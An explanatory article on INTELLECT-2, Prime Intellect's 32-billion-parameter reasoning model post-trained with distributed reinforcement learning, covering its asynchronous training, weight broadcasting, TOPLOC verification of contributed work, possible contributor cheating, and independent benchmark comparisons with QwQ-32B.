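# INTELLECT-2: a 32-billion-parameter model trained by globally distributed reinforcement learning

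## What INTELLECT-2 is and how its training was organised

INTELLECT-2 is a language model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that determine what a model writes. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, released it on 11 May 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and reuse it. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working, often thousands of words, before giving an answer. On hard problems, more working tends to produce better answers. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on mathematics and programming problems. Developers normally do that kind of training inside one cluster of closely linked machines, but most of the computing for INTELLECT-2 ran on machines that outsiders contributed over the internet.

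### Learning from answers that a program can check

Training a language model starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights on a huge body of text until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt, including the model's working, is called a rollout. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 owe much of their reasoning ability to RL.

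Scoring by hand would be far too slow, so the problems need answers that a program can check. *INTELLECT-2*, the project's technical report (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), describes a set of 285,000 problems. About 259,000 are in mathematics, where software compares the final answer with a known solution. The other 26,000 are Python programming tasks, where the model's code is run against tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Code that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0, because partial credit might encourage the model to memorise publicly available tests instead of solving the problem.

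INTELLECT-2 was trained with GRPO, an RL method from DeepSeek that compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 256 questions, or 4,096 rollouts in all. If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the group's average reward is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above that average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the update pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal. The software discarded such groups and kept collecting answers until it had a full batch.

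Jaghouar and colleagues also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks. They put a target length into each prompt and subtracted a penalty for missing it:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha \, |\, l_{\text{target}} - l_y \,|$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, $l_y$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. A correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over its target scored 0.7.

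Generating rollouts and updating weights make very different demands on hardware. A machine that generates rollouts needs only a copy of the model and some questions, and it can work alone before sending back a file of answers and scores. Machines that update a large model must also store a correction for every weight and a running record of earlier corrections. They exchange these figures constantly, so developers connect them with very fast links. Unlike pretraining, which consists entirely of updating, RL is mostly generation. In the INTELLECT-2 runs, generation took four to four and a half times as many arithmetic operations as updating. A developer can therefore spread generation across scattered machines and keep updating in one place, but the distant machines then generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model. This is called asynchronous RL.

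### From INTELLECT-1 to INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect was founded in 2023, according to Sacra's company profile, *Prime Intellect*. Fortune (2024) covered a funding round led by the investors Distributed Global and CoinFund. At the time, the company planned to pool computing power from around the world for start-ups and researchers without large data centres, and to let contributors share ownership of the resulting models.

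Prime Intellect began with pretraining. It first trained a model with 1 billion parameters, then INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion, which it pretrained on a trillion tokens across several continents and released in late 2024. Each site trained its own copy of the model, and then the sites merged their changes. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a cycle of about 38 minutes of independent training followed by 7 minutes of synchronising. *Covenant-72B* (2026), a paper on a later pretraining run with open entry, classes INTELLECT-1 as permissioned, with a whitelist of participants. Prime Intellect's instructions for joining, *Rent & Contribute Compute*, called for a rented machine with eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and listed the option of using one's own hardware as "coming soon".

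INTELLECT-2 switched from pretraining to RL and let anyone with a suitable machine take part. It also started from a finished model, QwQ-32B, which the Qwen team had built from its general model Qwen 2.5 and already trained with RL on checkable problems. Prime Intellect added a further round of RL, and QwQ-32B could already do most of what INTELLECT-2 can do.

Prime Intellect announced the launch on X on 15 April 2025 and the end of training on 29 April. GenAI Crew's summary, *Intellect-2*, dates the completion to August 2024, but the ID numbers of the two X posts it links to encode the April 2025 dates. The interval fits the two weeks that Jaghouar and colleagues give for their experiments. They ran several training runs in that time and report on two, an experimental run with target lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and the main run with 2,000 to 10,000. The target lengths on the model card,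 Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, suggest that the released model came from the main run. Prime Intellect released the weights, the training code and the problem set with its announcement of 11 May, *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025).

*Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Vincent Weisser, the chief executive, gives the computing cost as roughly $100,000. The technical report gives no figure to check this against, so the cost is less certain.

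### The path of one rollout

A machine must join the pool before it can generate rollouts. A guide from Prime Intellect reproduces the log of one server that joined, which had four A100s (an older Nvidia data-centre chip). The owner installs the company's worker software, which measures the GPUs, memory, disk and network speed. The owner then stakes 200 tokens as a deposit, which the company hands out during sign-up and the owner can lose for cheating. The software tries to register the machine on a shared ledger, but the provider is not yet on the whitelist, so it retries every ten seconds until it succeeds. After a further check, the orchestrator, a central server that hands out work, sends an invitation. The machine then regularly signals that it is running and receives its tasks in reply.

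A contributor's machine that generates rollouts is called an inference worker. It downloads the current weights (62 gigabytes) from the relay servers of a distribution system called SHARDCAST and computes a checksum to confirm that the copy is intact. It then looks up which training step still needs rollouts and draws questions for that step. A formula selects the questions based on the machine's address, the step number and the number of files the machine has already submitted, so the contributor can't pick easy problems or ones already finished. The worker generates the answers and scores them, using a protected environment on the contributor's machine to run any code the model has written.

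Next, the worker uploads a file containing the rollouts, the scores and a short fingerprint of the model's internal values. The upload triggers a ledger entry that alerts a validator. The validator uses the fingerprint and a method called TOPLOC to test whether the worker ran the required model. It also recomputes the selection of questions and checks that the scores fall within the permitted range and that the file loads. If the file fails, the contributor forfeits stake and the machine leaves the pool. Otherwise, the trainer reads the file. Once the trainer has its 4,096 usable rollouts, it updates the weights eight times and sends the new version to the relay servers, and the workers start the next step.

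### How decentralised the run was

Outsiders did only the generation, which was about four-fifths of the computation if one counts only generation and updating. They could decide when to join and leave, but the company controlled the problems, the reward, the training method and the weights.

Jaghouar and colleagues describe the trainer, the validators and the relay servers as trusted, meaning that contributors had no part in running them. They also acknowledge that the orchestrator and the discovery service (the register of machines that have signed up) were centralised. They decided against letting workers pass the weights directly to one another because that would have exposed each contributor's internet address to the others and invited attacks. Central coordination was also simpler, but it created single points of failure, and the run would have stopped if the company had switched off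 its servers. They planned to replace this arrangement with a peer-to-peer design. The ledger was outside the central server cluster, but it held records of ownership, registration and contributions and did not steer the training.

Under the stricter definitions in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, an AI governance paper by Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), INTELLECT-2's training was distributed rather than decentralised, although it ran on other people's hardware. The paper reserves "distributed" for training across physically distant pools of computing that a central entity coordinates, and "decentralised" for training on community-provided computing without any such entity. A system can be centralised algorithmically, when the model synchronises through a single server, or operationally, when an organisation tells each GPU what to do and monitors it. INTELLECT-2 was centralised in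 both ways, with one trainer and one orchestrator.

Writers use "decentralised" more loosely than that, even in the same paper. Kryś and colleagues write that no training protocol has yet become fully decentralised, but a footnote describes INTELLECT-2 as post-trained "in a decentralised manner". In the footnote, the word can only mean that many separate parties supplied the machines, which is also what most people in the field mean by it. Prime Intellect's technical report has "decentralized" in its title, while its release post, as it stood on the company's site in March 2026, has "globally distributed".

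The company's description of entry as "permissionless" is more accurate. The repeated ten-second attempts in the joining log look like a program waiting for an automatic update, not for someone to assess the applicant. Prime Intellect chose to let people in, but it could still have turned anyone away, because there was a whitelist, the orchestrator issued the invitations, and the relay servers accepted connections only from known machines.

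### How many took part

Published figures for participation range from 18 to more than 800, and they measure different things. Early in the run, Jack Clark reported 18 distinct contributors across America, Australia and Northern Europe in issue 409 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*. The technical report also thanks 18 contributors by name, though its wording allows for others. Some are organisations, such as Demeter Compute, and many of the names are pseudonyms. Two names, samsja19 and jackminong, closely match those of report authors Sami Jaghouar and Jack Min Ong, and primeprimeint1234 looks like a company account. Excluding these three leaves about 15 named outside contributors.

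The large figure comes from Epoch AI, which wrote in December 2025 that the run had coordinated over 800 nodes. A node is a machine, and one contributor can bring many. Epoch AI cites no source for the number, and it is not in the technical report or the company's launch and release posts. Epoch AI thanks Jaghouar and Fares Obeid, who both co-wrote the technical report, for comments on the article, so the figure may have come from the company privately. It could equally be a count of GPUs, or of every registration over the two weeks. The company did publish a total for a data-generation project two months later. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 1,253 GPUs, 736 of them in 92 large machines. If 800 machines had worked on INTELLECT-2, the company would probably have mentioned it. The evidence supports a couple of dozen contributors at most, using an unknown number of machines.

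Some contributors may have been paying for data-centre time rather than lending out idle computers, because people without hardware could rent GPUs through Prime Intellect and have the company assign them to the run. In its launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect said that four RTX 3090s, which are gaming cards, would be enough to take part. But the interview summary from TBPN Digest mentions H100s and A100s for this run and gaming cards only for the next one.

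### What the developers claim

In its release post, Prime Intellect says that "INTELLECT-2 demonstrates that globally distributed RL works." The developers' central argument is that RL suits scattered hardware because it is "inherently more asynchronous" than pretraining. They expect this advantage to grow as models reason at greater length, because generation will then take a larger share of the computing, and it needs no communication between machines. They also argue that a project can safely accept work from strangers, because TOPLOC detects a substituted or degraded model and takes far less time to check a rollout than a worker takes to produce it. They say that their training improved on QwQ-32B, which they describe as the state of the art for its size, in mathematics and coding.

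## Whether slow connections and untrusted machines can support reinforcement learning

For RL to work on scattered hardware, new weights must reach the workers before their answers become too outdated to learn from, and answers from strangers' machines must be reliable. Prime Intellect built its own software, PRIME-RL, to meet both needs. Other RL packages of the time, such as verl and TRL, alternated between generation and training within a single process. PRIME-RL runs them as separate programs that exchange only files, so a worker can join, slow down or drop out without interrupting the run.

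### Sending out the weights

SHARDCAST resembles the networks that deliver video to viewers. An origin server cuts the 62-gigabyte weights file into pieces and passes them to relay servers, which start forwarding pieces before they have the whole file. Each worker first tests every relay by downloading a dummy file, then chooses among them at random, favouring those that have been fast and reliable. The random choice keeps workers from all picking the fastest relay and clogging it. If a downloaded copy is corrupt, the worker waits for the next version, because a second download would probably finish too late to be useful.

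Jaghouar and colleagues report that a broadcast to all workers took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second. That is a good speed for home broadband but very slow for a data centre. If all the machines had waited for each broadcast, the trainer would have been idle for 14 minutes at every step.

In synchronous RL, generation and training take turns, and every answer comes from the current weights. Asynchronous RL avoids the wait by letting workers continue with the weights they already have. With a one-step delay, workers answer the next batch of questions while the trainer is still processing the previous batch, so their weights are one version old. INTELLECT-2 used a two-step delay, and the extra step allowed time to broadcast the new weights.

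### Whether the trainer had to wait

Jaghouar and colleagues say that this arrangement gave "nearly perfect computational overlap". They timed each stage in both runs:

| Stage | Short-answer run | Long-answer run |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast of new weights | 14 min | 14 min |
| From end of broadcast to a full verified batch | 22 min | 29 min |
| One training step | 22 min | 21 min |

In the short-answer run, these times fit together very well. If the trainer finishes a new version at minute 0, the workers have it by minute 14 and return a full batch by minute 36, just as the next version reaches them. The trainer doesn't need that batch until minute 44, when it has completed two more steps.

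The long-answer run is less clear. The batch arrives at minute 43, only a minute after the trainer is ready for it. But the next version reaches the workers at minute 35, when they have eight minutes of work left on the old batch. If workers need 29 minutes for every batch and the trainer uses one up every 21, the trainer will be idle for 8 minutes in every 29, or 28% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because fast workers could start on the next batch while slower machines and the validators finish the current one. Jaghouar and colleagues give neither the trainer's idle time nor the interval between its steps, either of which would settle the question. In any case, more workers would have eliminated the wait.

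So the network did not hold up the trainer, at least in the short-answer run. Prime Intellect's launch post goes further and says that the design "completely removes communication overhead". More accurately, communication still took time, but the run avoided leaving machines idle by training on answers from earlier versions of the model.

The broadcast now looks easy to shrink. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, cite INTELLECT-2's 14-minute broadcast as an example of the problem. They measured how many weights change from one update to the next in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Workers use a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and RL updates are so small that about 99% of the weights round to the same number as before. Sending only the weights that changed cut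 the traffic more than a hundredfold, and workers could still rebuild an exact copy. At INTELLECT-2's speeds, a hundredfold cut would shorten the broadcast to about 8 seconds. The saving would probably be somewhat smaller, because each INTELLECT-2 broadcast covered eight updates, and more weights change over eight updates than over one.

### How much of the computing was generation

Jaghouar and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the ratio of computation spent on generation to computation spent on training, which they give as about 4 in one part of the report and 4.5 in another. Both figures are surprisingly high. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to generate a token and about six to learn from it, so a ratio of 4.5 means that the workers generated more than 13 tokens for every token the trainer used. The trainer did discard questions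 whose answers were all right or all wrong, but it would have had to discard over 90% of the output to account for this ratio. The ratio may instead be based on how many operations the hardware could have performed in the time, in which case generation took fewer operations than the ratio implies.

### Learning from outdated answers

Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested whether delay harms learning. They repeated a published synchronous run, DeepScaleR, with delays of up to four steps, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a context limited to 2,048 tokens. At every delay, rewards during training followed the same path as in the synchronous run.

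This is encouraging, but INTELLECT-2 was about twenty times larger and had a maximum length of 32,000 tokens. Size matters because in the same team's experiments, small models trained stably while both 32-billion-parameter models they tried became increasingly unstable. Nobody ran a synchronous comparison at 32 billion parameters, so we do not know whether the two-step delay made the final model worse, or by how much.

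PRIME-RL also did not correct for the age of the answers. GRPO limits each update by comparing a token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones. PRIME-RL calculated the old probability with the trainer's weights at the start of the step, even if earlier weights had produced the answer two steps before.

The two-step delay was also longer than it sounds, because each step contained eight updates. The answers were therefore between 16 and 23 updates old when the trainer learned from them. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, show why it is better to measure the delay in updates. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using plain GRPO, and gave the generating copy new weights only every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Stability depended on that interval multiplied by the learning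 rate, which sets the size of each update. In the main experiment, every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less stayed stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed.

At INTELLECT-2's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the Llama results put the limit between 5 and 11 updates. INTELLECT-2's answers were much older than that, yet its rewards rose throughout. Song and colleagues stress that the limit varies with the model and the set-up, and INTELLECT-2 had safeguards that plain GRPO lacks, including a tight cap on the size of each update. But Song and colleagues also found that runs can improve for a while before they collapse, so rising rewards in a short run do not prove that it was stable.

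Other papers also suggest that long delays harm training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* cites a 2025 recommendation by Khatri and colleagues to keep the delay to eight steps or fewer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) varied only the maximum permitted delay and found that longer delays slow early training. *GAC* (2026) reports that plain GRPO loses substantial accuracy at a delay setting of 16 and collapses at 32.

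Corrections can recover most of the loss. With the method proposed in *GAC*, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.7% at a delay of 16, against 53.8% with synchronous training. *COPC* (2026) reports gains that persist at a delay of 64 steps, in training that ran 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous equivalent. Prime Intellect's newer software, which Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-3*, swaps in new weights while an answer is still being written and discards any answer that spans too many versions of the weights.

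Slow connections are therefore a manageable problem. INTELLECT-2's delay was moderate, and later methods tolerate much longer ones.

### How TOPLOC checks an answer

A contributor might run a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the right one, to get credit for more work than their machine could do. TOPLOC is meant to catch this. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Prime Intellect, describe the method in *TOPLOC*.

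As a language model processes a token, its last layer produces a long list of numbers called the final hidden state, from which the model computes the next token. A different model produces different numbers. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest values in the list and their positions. To save space, it fits a polynomial through these 128 points and stores only the coefficients, which take up 256 bytes, plus a 2-byte number needed to decode them.

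The validator then runs the required model on the question and the finished answer. This is far faster than generating the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens in a single pass, while the worker had to produce them one at a time. The validator finds its own 128 largest values at each checkpoint and compares them with the worker's.

Different graphics cards add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so two honest machines rarely agree to the last digit, and the validator can't expect an exact match. TOPLOC uses large values because these differences affect them least. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The validator rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas are too far apart where the exponents agree.

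The fingerprints for a 10,000-token answer take up about 81 kilobytes. The complete hidden states would take up roughly 100 megabytes, since a model of this size produces 5,120 two-byte numbers per token. For a batch of 4,096 such answers, the fingerprints total 330 megabytes, while the hidden states would total more than 400 gigabytes. Producing the fingerprints slowed the workers by about 1%.

### What TOPLOC detects

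Ong and colleagues report that, in their own experiments, TOPLOC rejected no honest work and accepted no altered work. Honest machines disagreed on at most 28 of the 128 exponents, even with different graphics cards and software. At least 67 exponents differed when the worker secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as to praise tacos in every response, and at least 125 differed when the worker used a different model. TOPLOC also caught workers that used 16-bit numbers when the validator required 32-bit ones.

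However, the conditions were easier than INTELLECT-2's. Most of the models had 8 to 10 billion parameters, and the hardware comparison used 400 prompts with answers of 512 tokens. Rounding errors build up as an answer gets longer. Ong and colleagues found only a moderate increase over about 2,000 tokens, but INTELLECT-2's answers often ran to many thousands. Ong and colleagues also chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in these same experiments, so the perfect score was not measured on fresh data.

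The most tempting way to cheat is probably to run the right model in 8-bit numbers, which takes less computing power. Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC can "reliably detect" compressed models. The *TOPLOC* paper says, more cautiously, that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit work is small, and that TOPLOC may only tell them apart reliably when worker and validator have the same hardware and software. INTELLECT-2 accepted a mixture of hardware, so TOPLOC may not have reliably detected this kind of cheating.

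Outside researchers have since tested TOPLOC on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). They conclude that a single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as compression. When they calibrated the scores for each model, however, the fingerprints from a few tokens were enough to detect a model compressed to 4 bits. INTELLECT-2 involved only one model, so Prime Intellect could have calibrated the threshold in the same way, but Jaghouar and colleagues do not say whether it did.

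Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) are more critical of TOPLOC in *TensorCommitments*. In their tests, it detected 82.59% of attacks, while their own method detected 96.02%. TOPLOC did well against added instructions like the taco one, but often missed changes that barely alter the last layer, such as noise in early layers or swapped words in a prompt. However, the researchers designed both the rival method and some of the attacks. Their results table also gives a detection rate of 0% for comparing the complete hidden states, which the text describes as a high-accuracy upper bound. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the weakness is plausible because TOPLOC checks only the last layer. Ong and colleagues themselves say that slight changes to a model's weights are hard to detect.

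### The checks around TOPLOC

TOPLOC has a more basic gap, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the required model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest worker could generate the answer with a small model, then run the required model over it once, as the validator does, to obtain genuine fingerprints.

Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added a check on token probabilities. A model assigns high probability to most tokens in text it generated itself. If a smaller model generated the text, the large model assigns very low probability to a noticeable share of the tokens, and the validator looks for this second, low-probability cluster. The check should catch a crude substitution, but it is weaker against someone who selects text that the large model rates as probable, or who generates many answers honestly and submits only some of them. Karvonen and colleagues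 propose a stricter test, in which worker and validator share the random numbers used to choose each token. Over 98% of the tokens then match exactly, which leaves a cheating worker very little freedom. Prime Intellect added a check of this type to SYNTHETIC-2, its later data-generation project.

Another check looks for answers cut short to save computation. An answer must either reach the maximum length or end with the model's end-of-text token, to which the model must have assigned a probability above 10%. Simpler checks cover question selection, score ranges and file format.

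Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually finishing within a minute, and relied on workers not knowing which files they would pick. Jaghouar and colleagues do not give the sampling rate, but even a low one catches most persistent cheats. If validators check one file in ten, a worker who submits 20 bad files has a 12% chance of escaping detection. Since the company had handed out the deposits, removal from the pool was probably a greater deterrent than losing the deposit.

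### What a dishonest contributor could still do

All of this assumes that the validators are honest, and contributors had no way to verify the validators' decisions. That is reasonable for a company training its own model, but it means the system protects only the company, not the contributors.

The rewards are a bigger weakness. Workers scored their own answers, and the only listed check on a score is that it falls within the permitted range. A worker could run the right model on the right questions and produce valid fingerprints, but report 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. The files also contained each answer's advantage, meaning its score relative to the other answers in its group. Calculating that requires the whole group, so a single machine probably produced all 16 answers to a question. If 4 of the 16 were right and the worker reversed the scores, the update would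 push the model towards the 12 wrong ones. The trainer could easily have recomputed the mathematics scores, and perhaps it did, but Jaghouar and colleagues do not mention it. Rechecking the scores for code would have required running the code again.

False scores are mainly a sabotage risk, because a lazy contributor gains nothing from them. One saboteur among many honest workers would do limited damage, but INTELLECT-2 had at most a couple of dozen contributors, and one with a lot of hardware could have supplied a large share of a batch.

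Jaghouar and colleagues do not say how many files the validators rejected or how many workers they removed during the run, so it is unclear how well the checks worked or whether anyone tried to cheat. The nearest evidence comes from SYNTHETIC-2. Prime Intellect reports that the median check there took one twenty-fifth of the computing needed to repeat the work, whereas INTELLECT-2's technical report gives a saving of "up to 100×". The company also reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or "37 slashes", which are penalties in which a worker loses a deposit. SYNTHETIC-2 produced 4 million samples, and dividing 37 by 4 million gives exactly that rate, so the company has counted every penalty as a mistake. If that is right, the checks almost never punished honest workers, but they also caught no cheats. If some of the 37 penalties were for real cheating, the reported false positive rate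 is too high.

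## Whether the training improved the model

Prime Intellect reports that INTELLECT-2 slightly outscored QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from, in mathematics and coding. The gains are too small to confirm with the tests Prime Intellect used, and an outside team that tested both models found no improvement. The most likely reasons for the lack of a clear improvement are the training recipe and the choice of starting model, but nobody has run the comparison that would rule out the distributed set-up as a cause.

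### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

About nine in ten of the 285,000 training problems were mathematics problems from two public collections, NuminaMath-1.5 and DeepScaleR. The coding tasks came from SYNTHETIC-1, an earlier Prime Intellect dataset. Because rewards were all-or-nothing, a problem was useful only if the model sometimes solved it and sometimes failed.

Jaghouar and colleagues saw how much problem difficulty matters when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating R1's written solutions. Its rewards barely rose on the full DeepScaleR set, but rose clearly once the team kept only the problems that the model solved between one and four times in eight attempts. They used the same model to filter the problems for INTELLECT-2.

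Filtering the problems with a small model was a questionable choice, because QwQ-32B is much stronger. A problem that the small model solves half the time may be routine for QwQ-32B. If QwQ-32B solves it 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will be right in 44% of cases, and at 99%, in 85% of cases. The software discarded such groups, so they didn't harm the model, but generating them took a lot of computation. Jaghouar and colleagues call this convenient because it gave more contributors something to do. The filter also removed problems that the small model failed eight times in a row, and QwQ-32B might have learned most from some of those. The technical report doesn't include QwQ-32B's success rate on the problems that remained, which would show how well the filter suited it.

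### The length reward

The idea of rewarding the model for hitting a target length came from L1, an earlier method that draws each target at random from a continuous range. Jaghouar and colleagues used a short list of targets instead, to make the task easier to learn. The penalty for missing the target was steep, at 0.0003 per token.

Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens and a correct answer runs to 6,000. Its reward is

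$$r = 1 - 0.0003 \times |2{,}000 - 6{,}000| = -0.2$$

With the reward formula as printed, a correct answer scores below 0 whenever it misses its target length by more than about 3,333 tokens. Misses that large were possible because answers could run to 32,000 tokens. With a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 20,000 tokens would score −4.4 and a wrong answer of exactly 2,000 tokens would score 0, so the update would favour the wrong answer.

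The formula also doesn't fit well with the rule for discarding groups. Sixteen correct answers of different lengths earn different rewards, so the group still provides a training signal about length. The software presumably discarded groups based on correctness alone, but the technical report doesn't say so.

The model did not learn to keep to its budget, although Prime Intellect's release post says that the length reward "lets users budget thinking tokens at inference time". Length penalties fell during both runs, but much more slowly than in trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues say that the runs were too short, and they wonder whether a heavier weight on length would have helped. That suggestion is odd if the formula is right, because the length penalty could already outweigh the reward for correctness. Perhaps the code limited the penalty in a way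 that the formula omits.

### A cap on the probability ratio

GRPO turns these rewards into changes to the weights $\theta$. Each update tries to increase

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\operatorname{mean}_{q}\ \operatorname{mean}_{i}\ \operatorname{mean}_{t}\ \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

The three means are over the questions $q$, the answers $i$ to each question and the tokens $t$ of each answer. $A_i$ is the answer's advantage, which is negative if the answer did worse than its group's average. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, since $\varepsilon$ was 0.2. INTELLECT-2's training departed from this formula in one respect, by giving every token equal weight, so that long answers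 counted for more than short ones.

The formula limits how far one step can go for a good answer. If the advantage is 1, a token's term grows with its probability only until the ratio reaches 1.2. Bad answers have no such limit, because the formula takes the smaller of two values. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 100, those values are −100 and −1.2, so the term is −100. A few tokens like that can dominate an update. The lack of a limit is deliberate, since it allows large updates away from bad answers, but Jaghouar and colleagues found that it was a major cause of sudden spikes and collapses in their larger models.

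They therefore capped the ratio at a value $\delta$, which they set to 4:

$$\min\Big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\delta)\,A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

The same token now contributes −4. Once the ratio passes 4, the term stays at −4 however high the ratio goes, so the token no longer changes the weights at all. The model therefore gets less correction on its most extreme errors, but Jaghouar and colleagues report that training became much more stable, and they cite a similar finding by the AI company MiniMax.

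### Remaining instability

The cap dealt with sudden spikes, but the gradients (the adjustments computed from each batch) still grew gradually during training, especially in larger models. Jaghouar and colleagues scaled down any gradient whose overall size exceeded 0.1, which delayed the problem but did not solve it.

Rising entropy was another warning sign. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. In the trial runs it fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards every time. A stronger penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model delayed the collapse but also slowed learning. The team also traced some collapses to torch.compile, a tool for speeding up the code, and switched it off.

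QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although both come from the same pretrained model. The distilled model had been trained on R1's written solutions, without RL. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that QwQ-32B's earlier RL made it less stable. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, which also differ in their training data. If they are right, starting from QwQ-32B left less time to train before a collapse, as well as less room for improvement.

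The runs were short. At 21 minutes a step, two weeks allow at most 960 steps, and the team divided that time among several runs.

### The developers' scores

Rewards rose during training, so the model got better at the kind of problem it was practising. To see whether this carried over, Jaghouar and colleagues ran INTELLECT-2 and QwQ-32B on five standard tests:

| Test | Content | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | Difference |
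|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 78.8 | 76.6 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 64.9 | 64.8 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 67.8 | 66.1 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.8 | 66.3 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 81.5 | 83.4 | −1.9 |

AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The model gained two-thirds of a question on AIME 2024 and a thirtieth of a question on AIME 2025. The scores must be averages over several attempts, because a single attempt can score 76.7 or 80.0 but nothing in between. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many attempts they averaged or give error margins.

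Without margins of error, a gain of 2.2 points is weak evidence that the training improved the model. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated tests of one unchanged model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose score on AIME 2024 ranged from 60.0 to 80.0. Even the running average fell by 2.2 points, from 72.5 after eight attempts to 70.3 after twenty.

The two models also received different prompts. INTELLECT-2 was told to think for 10,000 tokens, the longest target in its training, while QwQ-32B got its default prompt. The instruction alone could have changed the score, and giving QwQ-32B the same instruction would have shown whether it did.

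The model's score on IFEval fell by 1.9 points, nearly as much as its largest gain, 2.2 points on AIME 2024. Jaghouar and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to training only on mathematics and code, but anyone who counts the AIME gain as progress should also count this drop as a loss.

The developers write that QwQ-32B had already been through so much RL that large general gains were hard to get. They write that larger gains would probably require a better base model, such as Qwen3, or better data and tasks.

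### An outside test of both models

The best independent evidence comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They re-tested dozens of reasoning models with the same software and on rented machines of the same type. They ran each model ten times on the three smallest tests and three times on the others. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between runs:

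| Test | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.2 ± 2.4 | 76.3 ± 3.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.3 ± 6.6 | 69.0 ± 4.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 96.0 ± 2.7 | 96.2 ± 2.4 |
| MATH500 | 97.0 ± 0.3 | 97.5 ± 0.6 |
| Minerva | 49.8 ± 0.2 | 49.0 ± 0.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 1.0 |

INTELLECT-2 scored lower than QwQ-32B on five of the six benchmarks, but mostly by very little. Judging by the spread between runs, the margin of error on the difference is about ±2.5 points for AIME 2024 and ±5 points for AIME 2025, and both differences fall within it. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, INTELLECT-2's lead is larger than the spread between runs, but it was not significant in the team's test, which compares the two models question by question. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that INTELLECT-2 shows "no meaningful improvement" over QwQ-32B.

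Kryś and colleagues went further and wrote that INTELLECT-2 "seems to underperform relative to its base model". They cite the same project, but they wrote before it published these figures in a paper. The first version of the paper by Hochlehnert and colleagues, from April 2025, predates INTELLECT-2, so Kryś and colleagues probably relied on the project's online leaderboard. The published figures don't support their stronger claim, and the significance test couldn't have supported it either, because it tests only for improvement.

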